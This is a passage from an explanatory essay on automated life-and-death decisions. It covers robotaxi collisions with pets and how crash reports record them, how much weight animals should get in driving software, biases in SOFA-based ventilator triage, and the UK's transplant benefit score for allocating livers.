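A human driver who watched Brigman crouch and reach under the bumper would probably have checked before leaving, even though human drivers can't see under their cars either. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told The New York Times that Waymo's software predicts the movements of passersby well, but probably couldn't recognize that Brigman's crouching might signal a problem. The car pulled away once she had stepped back out of its path.

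Failing to detect what is under a car can also endanger people. In 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise failed to detect a woman pinned underneath it and dragged her 20 feet. California then revoked Cruise's license.

### Dogs that ran into the road

A Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco on May 21, 2023. According to Guzman (2023), in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*, Waymo said its system had correctly identified the dog, which ran out from behind a parked vehicle while the car was traveling at about 23 mph. The safety driver behind the wheel reported being unable to see the dog. Waymo later reconstructed the collision in simulation, compared its software with a model of an always attentive human driver, and concluded that the crash was unavoidable.

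As in the Santa Monica collision, that conclusion seems to take the car's speed as given. With the reaction time and braking from the previous section, a car needs about 13 m to stop from 23 mph and 7 m from 15 mph. If a dog appears 10 m ahead, only the slower car can stop before reaching it.

On November 30, 2025, another Waymo car in San Francisco hit an unleashed dog that a passenger estimated at 20 to 30 pounds. Waymo confirmed the collision in a statement to KTVU (*Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*), but didn't say whether the software had detected the dog. The passenger, who was traveling with his wife and children, wrote on Reddit that he had tapped the screen to try to stop the car, but that it kept going. He wasn't sure a human driver would have avoided the dog, but thought one would have reacted to a bump and a car full of screaming people. Waymo later confirmed that the dog had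 died.

### How the records count an animal

Guzman found that California's report on the 2023 collision lists the dog under property damage. The federal reports have one field for injuries and another for what the car hit. Two more federal reports, NHTSA's *Report 30270-8632* (2024) and *Report 30270-8612* (2024), cover dogs that survived collisions with Waymo cars in August 2024.

| Collision | What happened to the animal | Injury field | "Crash with" field |
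|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, San Francisco, August 2024 | injured | No Injuries Reported | Animal |
| Dog, Phoenix, August 2024 | injured | No Injuries Reported | Other, see Narrative |
| KitKat, October 2025 | died | No Injured Reported | Animal |

In all three reports, Waymo's written narrative mentions the injury or death. The injury field evidently covers only people, so the entries aren't false, but anyone who compiles statistics from that field will find no harm in these reports. Searching the other field for "Animal" would miss the Phoenix dog. It would also have missed the San Francisco dog before Waymo filed an update solely to correct that entry.

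The same event can be classified differently on a different form. The OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, lists the harm as "Physical (death)" and the affected party as "Other".

An animal can't file a complaint, and often nobody sees the collision. In *AI ethics* (2022), the philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse therefore call for AI systems to detect and record the harm they cause to animals, and for companies to report it to outsiders such as regulators, animal protection groups and pet owners. Recording a collision would be difficult for a car that doesn't notice it has hit anything, but the company could review its footage for collisions the car missed.

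### Size and the wrong victim

Singer and Tse looked for AI systems designed to protect animals on the road, and found evidence of them only for dogs, cats and animals big enough to damage the car and perhaps hurt its occupants, such as moose. Size is a sensible proxy for the danger to the people in the car but a poor one for the danger to the animal, as the Δv formula shows for a 2,000 kg car that hits a standing animal at 15 m/s.

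| Animal | Rough mass | Δv for the car | Δv for the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 kg | 0.04 m/s | 15.0 m/s |
| Small dog | 12 kg | 0.09 m/s | 14.9 m/s |
| Deer | 70 kg | 0.5 m/s | 14.5 m/s |
| Moose | 400 kg | 2.5 m/s | 12.5 m/s |

Hitting the moose changes the car's speed 67 times as much as hitting the cat. A real moose is even more dangerous, because the bumper knocks out its legs and its body can come through the windshield. But the animal's own Δv is high in every row and lowest for the moose. A planner that avoids animals in proportion to their size is therefore protecting the car's passengers, and an animal benefits only if it is large enough to hurt them.

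Even a Δv score for the animal would not have reflected the danger to KitKat, because a 5 mph collision is almost harmless by that measure. One of the car's wheels went over him, and each wheel of a 2,000 kg car carries about 500 kg.

### When to brake for an animal

Braking hard for an animal can hurt people. Passengers without seat belts may be thrown forward, and the driver behind may not stop in time.

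Suppose hard braking would cut a dog's chance of dying from 90% to 30% but add a 1% chance that the car behind hits the robotaxi and injures someone. Braking has the lower expected harm if the dog's death counts for more than one sixtieth as much as that injury. If no car is close behind, the added chance of an injury might be one in 10,000, which lowers the threshold to one 6,000th.

A rough weight is enough here, as it was in the earlier choice between a child and a van. A designer who puts the dog's death anywhere between those two fractions of an injury would have the car brake hard when the road behind is clear and more gently when another car is close behind. Swerving is harder to justify, because it can take the car into another lane or toward a person on the sidewalk.

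Waymo's cars brake for dogs. In both August 2024 collisions, the car braked heavily, from 12 mph in San Francisco and 20 mph in Phoenix, and the dog was able to run off afterward. Neither report mentions an injury to a person. The braking doesn't show that the software gives dogs any weight of their own, since it might brake the same way for any object of that size.

KitKat's case involved almost no trade-off. According to the report on the incident, the passengers hadn't fastened their seat belts, so a sudden stop after the car pulled out might have hurt them. Waiting at the curb until somebody had checked for him would have taken a little time and endangered nobody. If the software had known he was there, any moral weight above zero would have justified waiting.

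### How much an animal should count

One position, found in the German guidelines, is that people always come before animals and property. Almost everyone would agree when the choice is between a child and a dog. But if the rule forbids even the smallest risk to a person for an animal's sake, a car could hardly ever brake hard for a dog. Robotaxis already expose people to small risks to save their passengers time. If a robotaxi may take such a risk to arrive ten seconds sooner, but not a smaller one to spare a dog, its rules rank convenience above the dog. It would be more consistent to give people absolute priority only when the risk to them is above some threshold.

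Another position treats an animal as property, as California's form does, and counts the owner's loss as the harm. A company then at least owes the owner money, but harm to strays and wild animals doesn't count, and an ordinary cat costs less to replace than a headlight. A neighbor soon gave KitKat's owner, Mike Zeidan, a white kitten, which reduced his loss to about zero by replacement cost, but The New York Times reported that he was still grieving.

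The property view also leaves out the animal's suffering, which most people think matters at least a little. *Seen but overlooked*, a paper on animals in AI ethics, cites many countries' animal welfare laws as evidence that animals' interests count to some extent.

Singer and Tse go further and defend "equal consideration of similar interests". If a cut hurts a dog as much as a similar cut hurts a person, both have the same interest in avoiding it, and the dog's interest shouldn't count for less because of its species. In the expected-harm sum, every being that can suffer then gets the same moral weight, w, and any differences between them enter through the severity, s. Some deaths are still worse than others, because some beings have a greater interest in continuing to live, so a planner built on this view could still choose to hit a dog rather than a child every time.

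Singer and Tse think a car that can't avoid hitting an animal should prefer to kill it instantly rather than leave it to die slowly from its injuries. A planner that always minimizes Δv might instead slow the car just enough to turn an instant death into a lingering one. Braking is still usually better for the animal, because a slower collision also gives it a better chance of surviving.

An obvious objection to this view is that it asks too much. Cars kill insects on almost every trip, and if insects can suffer, the only ethical choice in some areas might be not to drive there. Singer and Tse accept that nobody would buy a car that wouldn't take them where they wanted to go, so the most scrupulous manufacturers would lose out to the others. They add that each extra being included in the car's decision requires more computation, when there may be less than a second to decide. They propose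 starting with animals that are easy to identify. Their later presentation, *Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (2023), puts mid-size vertebrates first and small ones second.

Singer and Tse make an exception for very large numbers. In places such as Christmas Island, tens or even hundreds of millions of crabs can appear on the roads during their seasonal migration, and a short drive may kill or injure hundreds. Singer and Tse are less sure that crabs can suffer than that dogs can, but they think the numbers are reason enough for a car not to drive over them. The island's administration closes some roads during the migration, which protects crabs without requiring cars to detect them.

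A company can do something similar with its routes. In April 2026, a self-driving car operated by Avride killed a duck nesting near a lake in Austin and drove on. Avride then temporarily kept its cars off the roads around the lake (Landymore, 2026, *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*). A detour adds a minute or two to passengers' trips and doesn't require anyone to decide how much a duck's life is worth.

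### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's defenders reply that human drivers kill far more animals. Human drivers kill hundreds a year in San Francisco, according to The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025), though the city doesn't keep count. A few weeks after KitKat died, the city's animal control agency had the bodies of 12 other cats in its cooler, all probably hit by cars, and none had made the news. Human drivers also killed 43 people in the city in 2024.

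This is a good reply to anyone who takes KitKat's death as proof that robotaxis are unusually dangerous to animals. But a comparison with human drivers needs rates per mile, and the available counts are too incomplete to give them. Mission Local estimated that US drivers hit probably more than a million animals a year, or about 0.3 per million miles. Singer and Tse cite an estimate of 89 to 340 million a year for birds alone, or about 28 to 106 per million miles. The rate for human drivers can therefore differ by a factor of hundreds, depending on which animals are counted.

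Waymo reported at least nine crashes with animals between July 2025 and July 2026, six of them with domestic animals, according to Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026). If its cars drove 100 million miles in that time and hit birds at the national rate, they would have killed at least 2,800 birds. Birds are probably safer on city streets than on fast country roads, but 2,800 is so far above nine that most collisions with small animals almost certainly go unreported. The same is true of human drivers, so current records can't show whether they or Waymo's cars hit animals more often.

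Singer and Tse, by contrast, think human drivers were always wrong to ignore the animals they hit, for instance by not slowing down at dusk, when more animals are about. Human drivers may have some excuse, because they often can't react in time. An automated car can detect an animal earlier and brake sooner, so its makers have a responsibility that human drivers lacked. Singer and Tse also worry that if it becomes normal for automated cars to hit animals as often as human drivers do, this will be hard to change later.

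### Proposed laws

After KitKat's death, Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission District on the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed a resolution asking California to let local voters decide whether robotaxis may operate where they live. She argued that a human driver can be held accountable, but a robotaxi has nobody inside who can be. None of the experts Mission Local contacted supported the idea, and Cummings called county-by-county bans a "bureaucratic nightmare". Local votes would determine where robotaxis drive rather than how they treat animals.

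The No Kill Advocacy Center, an animal welfare group, asked for a law requiring automated cars to brake for cats and other small animals. Its *Waymo hits a dog* cites Singer and Tse for the claim that carmakers have chosen not to protect small animals such as cats, but Singer and Tse explicitly exempt dogs and cats from that criticism. A duty to brake would probably help squirrels and raccoons more than pets. It would not have saved KitKat, because the car was stopped and could not detect him underneath it. A rule for his case would have to cover when a stopped car may start moving, for example by requiring it to wait for a remote worker's approval if someone has just reached under it.

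A softer measure is for companies and governments to mention sentient animals explicitly in their AI principles. *AI Ethics Guidelines* argues that they should, but expects a modest effect at best. In 2022, Singer and Tse found that only two of 68 sets of AI principles could be read as covering animals.

### Tesla and the grey kittens

Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, which need light and contrast to distinguish an animal from the road. Waymo's newest cars have four lidars and six radars as well as cameras, according to Popa (2026, *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*). In early October 2026, Tesla extended its evening service in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that the main remaining problem was avoiding running over pets at night, "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

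Small animals are harder to detect, especially when contrast is poor. On the invented scale from the previous section, a detector needs a figure to be 50 pixels tall, so a cat 25 cm high becomes detectable at 5 m. A car can stop within that distance only at 12 mph or less.

Musk rejects lidar as the answer and maintains that cameras can work very well in the dark with the right software. Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, notes that this describes what the software might achieve rather than how the Austin cars perform now. About ten days after his post, Musk was calling Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" and promoting an update for detecting animals at night, as Price (2026) reported in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*. According to Ghanamma, Musk said Tesla had solved the problem but gave no data or release date.

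The crash reports can't support his comparison. Tesla reported one animal collision, involving a supervised car, in the year when Waymo reported nine. But Popa put Tesla's driverless fleet in Austin at about 17 cars in August, against roughly 4,000 for Waymo. At Waymo's rate per car, 17 cars would have about 0.04 reported animal collisions a year. Even if those 17 cars had no reported animal collisions in a year, the rule of three would only put Tesla's rate below about 80 times Waymo's.

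Tesla could settle the matter by publishing its miss rate for small animals at night, measured on test tracks with dummies. The result would also matter for people, since a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road contrasts little with the background. Potter reports that NHTSA is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility that involved the company's driver assistance software.

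## Ventilator triage by organ failure score

A hospital with too few ventilators, the machines that breathe for people whose lungs are failing, has to choose between patients' lives repeatedly until the shortage ends. A robotaxi hardly ever has to make such a choice. During COVID-19, US states relied on "crisis standards of care", rules for deciding who gets treatment when there isn't enough for everyone. Most of these rules ranked adults by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a severity score from 1996.

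### From six organs to a place in line

SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure) and adds the scores, so totals run from 0 to 24. *The SOFA score* lists all the cut-offs, and the table shows the two ends of each scale.

| Organ system | Main measurement | 0 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen breathed in | above 400 | below 100, with breathing support |
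| Circulation | mean blood pressure (mmHg) | above 70 | high doses of drugs to raise it |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale (3 to 15) | 15 | below 6 |
| Liver | bilirubin (mg/dL) | below 1.2 | above 12 |
| Clotting | platelets (thousands per microliter) | above 150 | below 20 |
| Kidneys | creatinine (mg/dL) or urine output | below 1.2 | above 5, or almost no urine |

Crisis standards then divide the totals into priority bands. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared three widely imitated systems.

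| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| Fourth | 12 or more | none | 15 or more |

A patient with a score of 8 is in the first band in Maryland but the second in the other two states. Some systems also count other illnesses. A model policy from the University of Pittsburgh (2020) gives each patient a priority score from 1 to 8, based on their SOFA score and whether their life expectancy is severely limited.

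By May 2020, 26 states had published ventilator guidelines, and 15 of them used SOFA for the first ranking of adults. In a later count, 31 of 36 states' guidelines used it, and 12 of those used nothing else. SOFA was attractive in an emergency because it uses routine measurements, gives the same result whoever the patient's doctor is, and can be calculated by a computer. A hospital system in Rochester, New York, set up software that collected the necessary data on every inpatient every 30 minutes (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024, *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*).

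### What each substitution loses

The stated aim of the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) was to save the most lives. Nobody can measure in advance how many lives a decision will save, so the guidelines use each patient's chance of leaving the hospital alive instead. They then use a SOFA score as a stand-in for that chance, and a band of scores as a stand-in for the exact score.

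The first substitution leaves out how much the ventilator improves a patient's chance of survival. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of surviving with a ventilator and 30% without, while another has a 50% chance with one and none without. Ranking by survival with a ventilator favors the first patient, but giving it to the second saves more lives on average (0.5 rather than 0.3). The length of treatment also matters, because one patient who needs a ventilator for 20 days can use up the time that two others would have needed for 10 days each.

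The second substitution uses SOFA to predict death. Its designers wanted it to describe organ failure instead, and they set the points by expert consensus, according to Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*. The total counts a point for the liver the same as a point for the brain, whether or not they carry the same risk.

Hospitals also usually score a missing test as 0, so an organ that nobody has tested counts as healthy. This makes the score vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because a doctor who wants her patient to get a ventilator has a reason not to order a bilirubin test.

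The final substitution, from scores to bands, loses much of the score's predictive power. Researchers often measure this power by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect predictor. Among 15,122 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators at 86 US health systems, SOFA had an AUC of only 0.66, and sorting the scores into bands reduced it to 0.54. Age alone predicted death better than either, with an AUC of 0.71.

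Bands do so badly partly because most patients end up in the same one. In Rochester, 86% of ventilated patients had scores that New York would put in its first band. Two ventilated patients picked at random would therefore be in the same band about three quarters of the time. New York breaks ties by lottery, so most choices between two patients would be left to chance, even though the rule appears to rank them by medical need.

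A triage rule designed to save the most lives gives every patient the same moral weight and uses the score only to estimate the chance of survival. But an error in that estimate can have the same effect as an unequal weight. If a woman's chance of survival is 60% and the score implies 50%, she gets the same priority as if her life counted for five sixths as much as other people's.

### How often hospitals used the rules

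Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, a blog post from early 2021, said that no hospital had yet had to use its crisis standards. In September 2021, during the delta surge, Idaho activated its standards for the first time, with priority scores based on patients' likelihood of survival (Fortune, 2021). It extended them statewide on September 16, according to Associated Press' *COVID-19 surge forces health care rationing in parts of West* (2021). Alaska then activated crisis standards for 20 health care facilities, and its largest hospital began using a triage team to make rationing decisions (Advisory Board, 2021). MuckRock's *Idaho COVID-19 surge drove patient transfers* found that Idaho's northern Panhandle stayed under crisis standards for more than 100 days.

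Activating the standards lets a hospital do many things short of refusing someone a ventilator. Health workers in Minnesota reported informal rationing at the bedside, although the state did not change how it allocated intensive care. There seems to be almost no public record of a patient losing a ventilator because of a SOFA score, so most of the evidence about the rules comes from applying them to the records of patients who had been treated normally.

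### Tests of racial bias

In *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) studied 113,158 Black and White patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In a simulation based on actual deaths, the score wrongly placed 9.4% of all Black patients, or about 2,600 people, below the top priority band. They made up roughly four fifths of the Black patients in the lower bands.

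Miller and colleagues examined the same question using data from 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had the same median organ failure score, 4, and similar shares fell into Pennsylvania's top band (66.9% and 68.0%). But within that band, 2.7% of Black patients died in the hospital, compared with 3.8% of White patients. Among top-band patients at the same hospital, Black patients had 35% lower odds of death than White patients.

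This may explain why some studies found no bias. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* found no significant association between race and priority score among 1,127 patients in two hospitals. Miller and colleagues reply that such a comparison doesn't check survival. If one group is more likely to survive, an accurate score should give it better priority on average, so equal priority can be a sign of error. Results also vary between hospitals. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* reports that when staff scored 498 intensive care patients in advance during a COVID-19 surge, the proportion of Black patients placed in the lowest priority group was nearly twice that of other patients.

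Miller and colleagues counted the Black patients whom the score misplaced by raising the threshold for Black patients until those who qualified had the same death rate as the White patients who qualified. The threshold had to rise by about two points. If only the top band had received treatment, the error would have affected 15.6% of Black patients' stays under Pennsylvania's thresholds, 9.0% under New York's and 6.5% under Maryland's.

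These figures probably overestimate how many patients would move up under an accurate score, because the method equalizes the average risk of everyone who qualifies instead of the risk at the cut-off. In Pennsylvania's second band, 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of White patients died. Most Black patients in that band were at much higher risk than the typical patient in the top band, and at only slightly lower risk than White patients in their own band. The score does appear to be biased, but the estimated size of the bias depends heavily on the method used to measure it.

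Part of the gap comes from age. The Black patients were almost eight years younger on average, and younger people are more likely to survive a given degree of organ failure. SOFA doesn't include age, so it overestimates their risk of dying. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis narrowed the gap but didn't remove it.

### Two points for creatinine

Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients have higher average levels than White patients with equal kidney function. In their data, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than White patients with the same kidney points.

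A hypothetical patient on breathing support has an oxygen ratio of 180 (3 points), a mean blood pressure of 65 (1 point) and a creatinine level of 2.1 mg/dL (2 points). His other organs are normal.

| | Lungs | Circulation | Kidneys | Total | Pennsylvania band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine of 2.1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | second |
| Creatinine of 1.9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | first |
| Kidneys left out | 3 | 1 | none | 4 | first |

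If the patient's creatinine is 0.2 higher than that of another man with equal kidney function, he drops a band for no medical reason. In New York or Maryland he would be in the top band in every row, so the harm depends on the threshold as well as the test.

Kidney points would be left out for every patient, so the change helps him only if it moves him ahead of someone else. Suppose a woman with healthy kidneys has 5 points from other organs. His full score is 6, so she ranks ahead of him. Without kidney points, his score falls to 4 while hers stays at 5, which puts him first.

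Ashana and colleagues found that leaving out creatinine reduced the racial error, and Colorado adopted a modified SOFA score in 2021 to address the same problem. But kidney failure is dangerous, and without creatinine a patient whose kidneys have just shut down would get no points for it. Creatinine is also only part of the explanation. Miller and colleagues found an error in the other direction for platelets, where Black patients had 9% higher odds of death at the same score.

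Ashana and colleagues also tested the Laboratory-based Acute Physiology Score (LAPS2). It predicted deaths better than SOFA, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.68, and was better calibrated. But it still overestimated deaths among Black patients, so replacing SOFA with LAPS2 would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### Disabled patients and children

A long-standing condition can also raise creatinine. In Miller and colleagues' data, 20.4% of Black patients had a history of kidney disease, compared with 11.9% of White patients. Someone who has been on dialysis for ten years may get 4 kidney points on an ordinary day. A new illness that added 2 points would take her out of Pennsylvania's top band, while a person who normally scores 0 could gain 5 points and stay in it.

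The brain score has a similar problem. The Glasgow Coma Scale adds up points for opening the eyes, speaking and moving. A woman with cerebral palsy who is alert and follows instructions but has never spoken gets 4 for her eyes, 1 for speech and 6 for movement. Her total of 11 adds 2 points to her SOFA score, just as it would for someone whose total had dropped to 11 because of an infection. ANCOR's *Idaho, Montana and Alaska Announce Crisis Standards of Care at Hospitals* (2021) warned that activating the standards raised concerns about the treatment of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities.

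Some long-standing conditions reduce the chance of surviving a severe illness, but that doesn't justify counting old and new organ failure equally. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* notes that SOFA does not distinguish between the two. A hospital could subtract the points a patient has when well, then add a separate allowance for any condition that the evidence links to lower survival.

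The adult cut-offs would give some very sick children too much priority and some healthier ones too little. A healthy toddler has a creatinine of roughly 0.3 mg/dL, so a level of 1.1 suggests serious kidney trouble, but it scores 0 on the adult scale. A healthy baby's mean blood pressure can be below 70 mmHg, which scores a point.

Pediatric organ failure scores use cut-offs that change with age. New York's 2015 guidelines added separate protocols for children and newborns, and 14 states had pediatric guidelines by May 2020. If a child and an adult need the same ventilator, a hospital can't compare their scores directly, because a 6 on a child's scale and a 6 on an adult's can imply different chances of survival. The hospital would first have to convert both scores into probabilities.

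### Lotteries and ranking by age

One way to avoid these errors is to draw lots instead of predicting who will survive. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, whatever their race, age or disability, but it will sometimes give a ventilator to a person who is very unlikely to survive. Herington and colleagues estimated how many more people would die as a result.

The researchers used the records of 3,707 adult admissions in Rochester that involved a ventilator between April 2020 and May 2021. In the main simulation, they paired patients at random and used the rule being tested to decide which patient in each pair got the only ventilator. They assumed that patients who got a ventilator would have the same outcome as in reality and that the others would die. They repeated this 1,000 times for each rule.

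The table shows how many more lives each rule saved than a lottery did, per 1,000 patients in each group. Life-years are the years survivors could expect to live.

| Rule | Lives, all patients | Black patients | Hispanic patients | White patients | Life-years, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 | 3,419 |
| Colorado 2020 (SOFA, illnesses and age) | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 | 2,681 |
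| SOFA without bands | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 | 842 |
| New York 2015 (SOFA in three bands) | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 409 |
| Maryland 2021 (SOFA in bands and severe illness) | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 | 423 |

New York's rule saved only 13 more people per 1,000 than drawing lots. That is a small gain for such a complex system, but choosing the simpler lottery would still mean 13 more deaths per 1,000. Using the full SOFA score instead of bands saved another three or four. Herington and colleagues suggest that the wide bands explain much of the weak performance in New York and Maryland.

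The two rules that considered age saved the most lives and the most life-years, so hospitals in this simulation didn't have to choose between the two goals. The differences shrank when ventilators were less scarce. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, ranking by age saved only about three more people per 1,000 than New York's rule.

The age rule favored Black and Hispanic patients because they were younger, at 56 and 53 on average, compared with 64 for White patients. Herington and colleagues describe choosing New York's more equal rule as "levelling down", since it would deprive Black and Hispanic patients of large gains while making little difference to White patients. This somewhat understates the age rule's harm to White patients. Applying the table's figures to the number of patients in each group implies that switching from New York's rule to the age rule would save more people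 overall, with about 70 more Black and Hispanic survivors but about 25 fewer White survivors.

The Rochester results may not hold elsewhere. White patients there had slightly higher SOFA scores than Black patients, and the region has another large hospital system that may treat a different mix of people. The simulation also didn't include taking ventilators away from patients who weren't improving, which many real protocols would do.

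Ranking strictly by age puts a 50-year-old ahead of a 70-year-old, however sick the younger patient is, and Herington and colleagues note that the legality of such rules is uncertain. Of the six protocols compared in *Winning the Lottery*, three ignore age and Pennsylvania's uses it only to break ties. A milder option is to use age as one of several predictors of survival. In the data from 86 health systems, age and SOFA together had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for SOFA alone. Using age this way would give a young person's life no extra moral weight and would probably also correct the part of the racial error that comes from ignoring age. It would still lower many old people's chances of getting a ventilator, so the legal objection might remain.

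### The 2025 revision

*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) updated the score with data from 3.3 million adult patients in nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems and the 24-point scale but has new cut-offs and covers newer treatments. It predicts deaths in intensive care only slightly better than the original, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.77. Its designers weren't mainly trying to improve prediction, and they say its use in children needs further research.

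Priority bands set for the original SOFA score don't suit SOFA-2. The invented patient with a creatinine of 2.1 still gets 2 kidney points, but his oxygen ratio of 180 now gives 2 points instead of 3. His total falls to 5, which would move him into Pennsylvania's top band with no change in his condition. Among 289,000 US patients, 40% had a lower total under SOFA-2 and 11% had a higher one. A state that adopted SOFA-2 but kept its old thresholds would put even more patients in the top band and leave more decisions to the tie-breaker.

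The changes are mixed for disabled patients. An alert person who can't speak can now get 0 brain points by giving a thumbs-up or making a fist on request. But long-term dialysis scores 4, even on days between sessions. The new score also adds a point for drug treatment of delirium. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) counted olanzapine and quetiapine among the qualifying drugs. Many people take these every day for schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so software that reads only the medication list could give them a point for an organ failure they don't have.

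Ellen and colleagues tested SOFA-2 on 64,015 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital. They found no significant racial differences in how well the score separated patients who died from those who survived, and only modest differences in calibration. This is encouraging, but the hospital had no recorded race for 14.3% of the patients, and those patients died at nearly twice the overall rate.

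The errors by age were much larger. The AUC fell from 0.85 for patients aged 18 to 44 to 0.72 for those 75 and over. SOFA-2 also overestimated deaths among the young and underestimated them among the old. At a score of 10, 19.3% of the youngest group and 24.5% of the oldest died, but a triage rule based only on SOFA-2 would give both groups the same priority.

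## Liver allocation by predicted life-years

Since March 20, 2018, the UK's National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adults on the waiting list by a Transplant Benefit Score, which is the time a patient can expect to live with the liver on offer minus the time she can expect to live without it. The score is meant to estimate how much a transplant adds. Ventilator triage leaves out this kind of benefit because it ranks patients by a rough estimate of whether they will survive with treatment. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the scheme's aims as more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the list.

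There are not enough donor livers for everyone who needs one. On April 1, 2023, the UK liver transplant waiting list had 815 people on it and another 1,148 joined over the next year, but only 884 received a transplant (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, 2026). Before 2018, most livers went to the transplant center responsible for the donor's area, where doctors chose the patient.

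The score determines the recipient in only some cases. The software first offers each liver to a few priority groups, such as people who will die soon without a transplant, and doctors still choose who receives livers from donors who died because their hearts stopped. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) implies that the score determined the recipient in 2,389 of 6,623 transplants, or about 36%.

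### The two survival models

One statistical model predicts how long a patient will live with this liver, and a second predicts how long she will live if she stays on the waiting list. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the original version used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 about the patient and six about the donor. Those about the patient include age, type of liver disease, five blood tests and, for people with liver cancer, the number and size of their tumors. Those about the donor include age, cause of death and diabetes.

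Both models start from a survival curve for an average patient and adjust it for the individual:

S(t) = S₀(t)^r

Here S₀(t) is the average patient's chance of being alive at time t, and r is this patient's risk of dying as a multiple of the average. If the average patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year, a patient with twice the risk has a 64% chance (0.8²).

The area under a survival curve up to five years is the average time that such a patient lives during those five years. The score is the difference between two of these areas:

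score = ∫₀⁵ S_with(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_without(t) dt

Any time a patient lives after the fifth year counts for nothing.

Survival without a transplant is harder to predict than survival with one, because patients rarely stay on the list for long. A 2021 methods paper for NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* reports few data beyond two years. The developers therefore took the average survival curve for the current version from published research and other registries.

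Doctors also used to give livers mostly to patients in the greatest need, so the sickest people tended to leave the list before the records could show how soon they would have died without a transplant. Treating them as ordinary survivors would make waiting look safer than it is. The original model corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, but the later analysis that selected the current inputs did not use those weights. The software nevertheless calculates scores in days to five decimal places, so one patient can outrank another by less than a second of predicted life.

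### A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old

In an invented example of the five-year cap's effect, a 25-year-old woman and a 60-year-old man both match the same liver. For simplicity, each has a constant death rate of λ per year, so the average time lived within h years is (1 − e^(−λh)) / λ.

| | 25-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate with the liver | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| Death rate without it | 0.3 | 1.0 |
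| Years lived out of the next five, with the liver | 4.70 | 4.32 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without it | 2.59 | 0.99 |
| Score in years | 2.11 | 3.33 |

The man gets the liver because he would die sooner without it. With the transplant, the woman would live another 40 years on average, compared with his 17, but the score includes only 4.70 of her years and 4.32 of his.

Lengthening the horizon eventually reverses the order.

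| Horizon | Gain for the 25-year-old | Gain for the 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 10 years | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| 20 years | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Lifetime | 36.7 | 15.7 |

The two patients would tie with a horizon of about 14 years, so the man would still be ahead if the horizon were doubled to ten. The cap gives full moral weight to each of the next five years of a person's life and none to later years. Most transplant patients live through nearly all of those five years, so the first half of the score hardly varies and the ranking depends mainly on who is likely to die soon.

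### When the younger patient can wait

The lifetime figures are calculated as if the patient who misses this liver never gets another. If the woman can safely wait for the next one, treating the man first might save them both. The table gives the total years the two would live, on average, if a second liver arrives later and the other patient, if still alive, receives it.

| Arrival of the second liver | Man first | Woman first |
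|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| After 1 year | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| After 2 years | 40.1 | 43.1 |
| Never | 20.0 | 41.0 |

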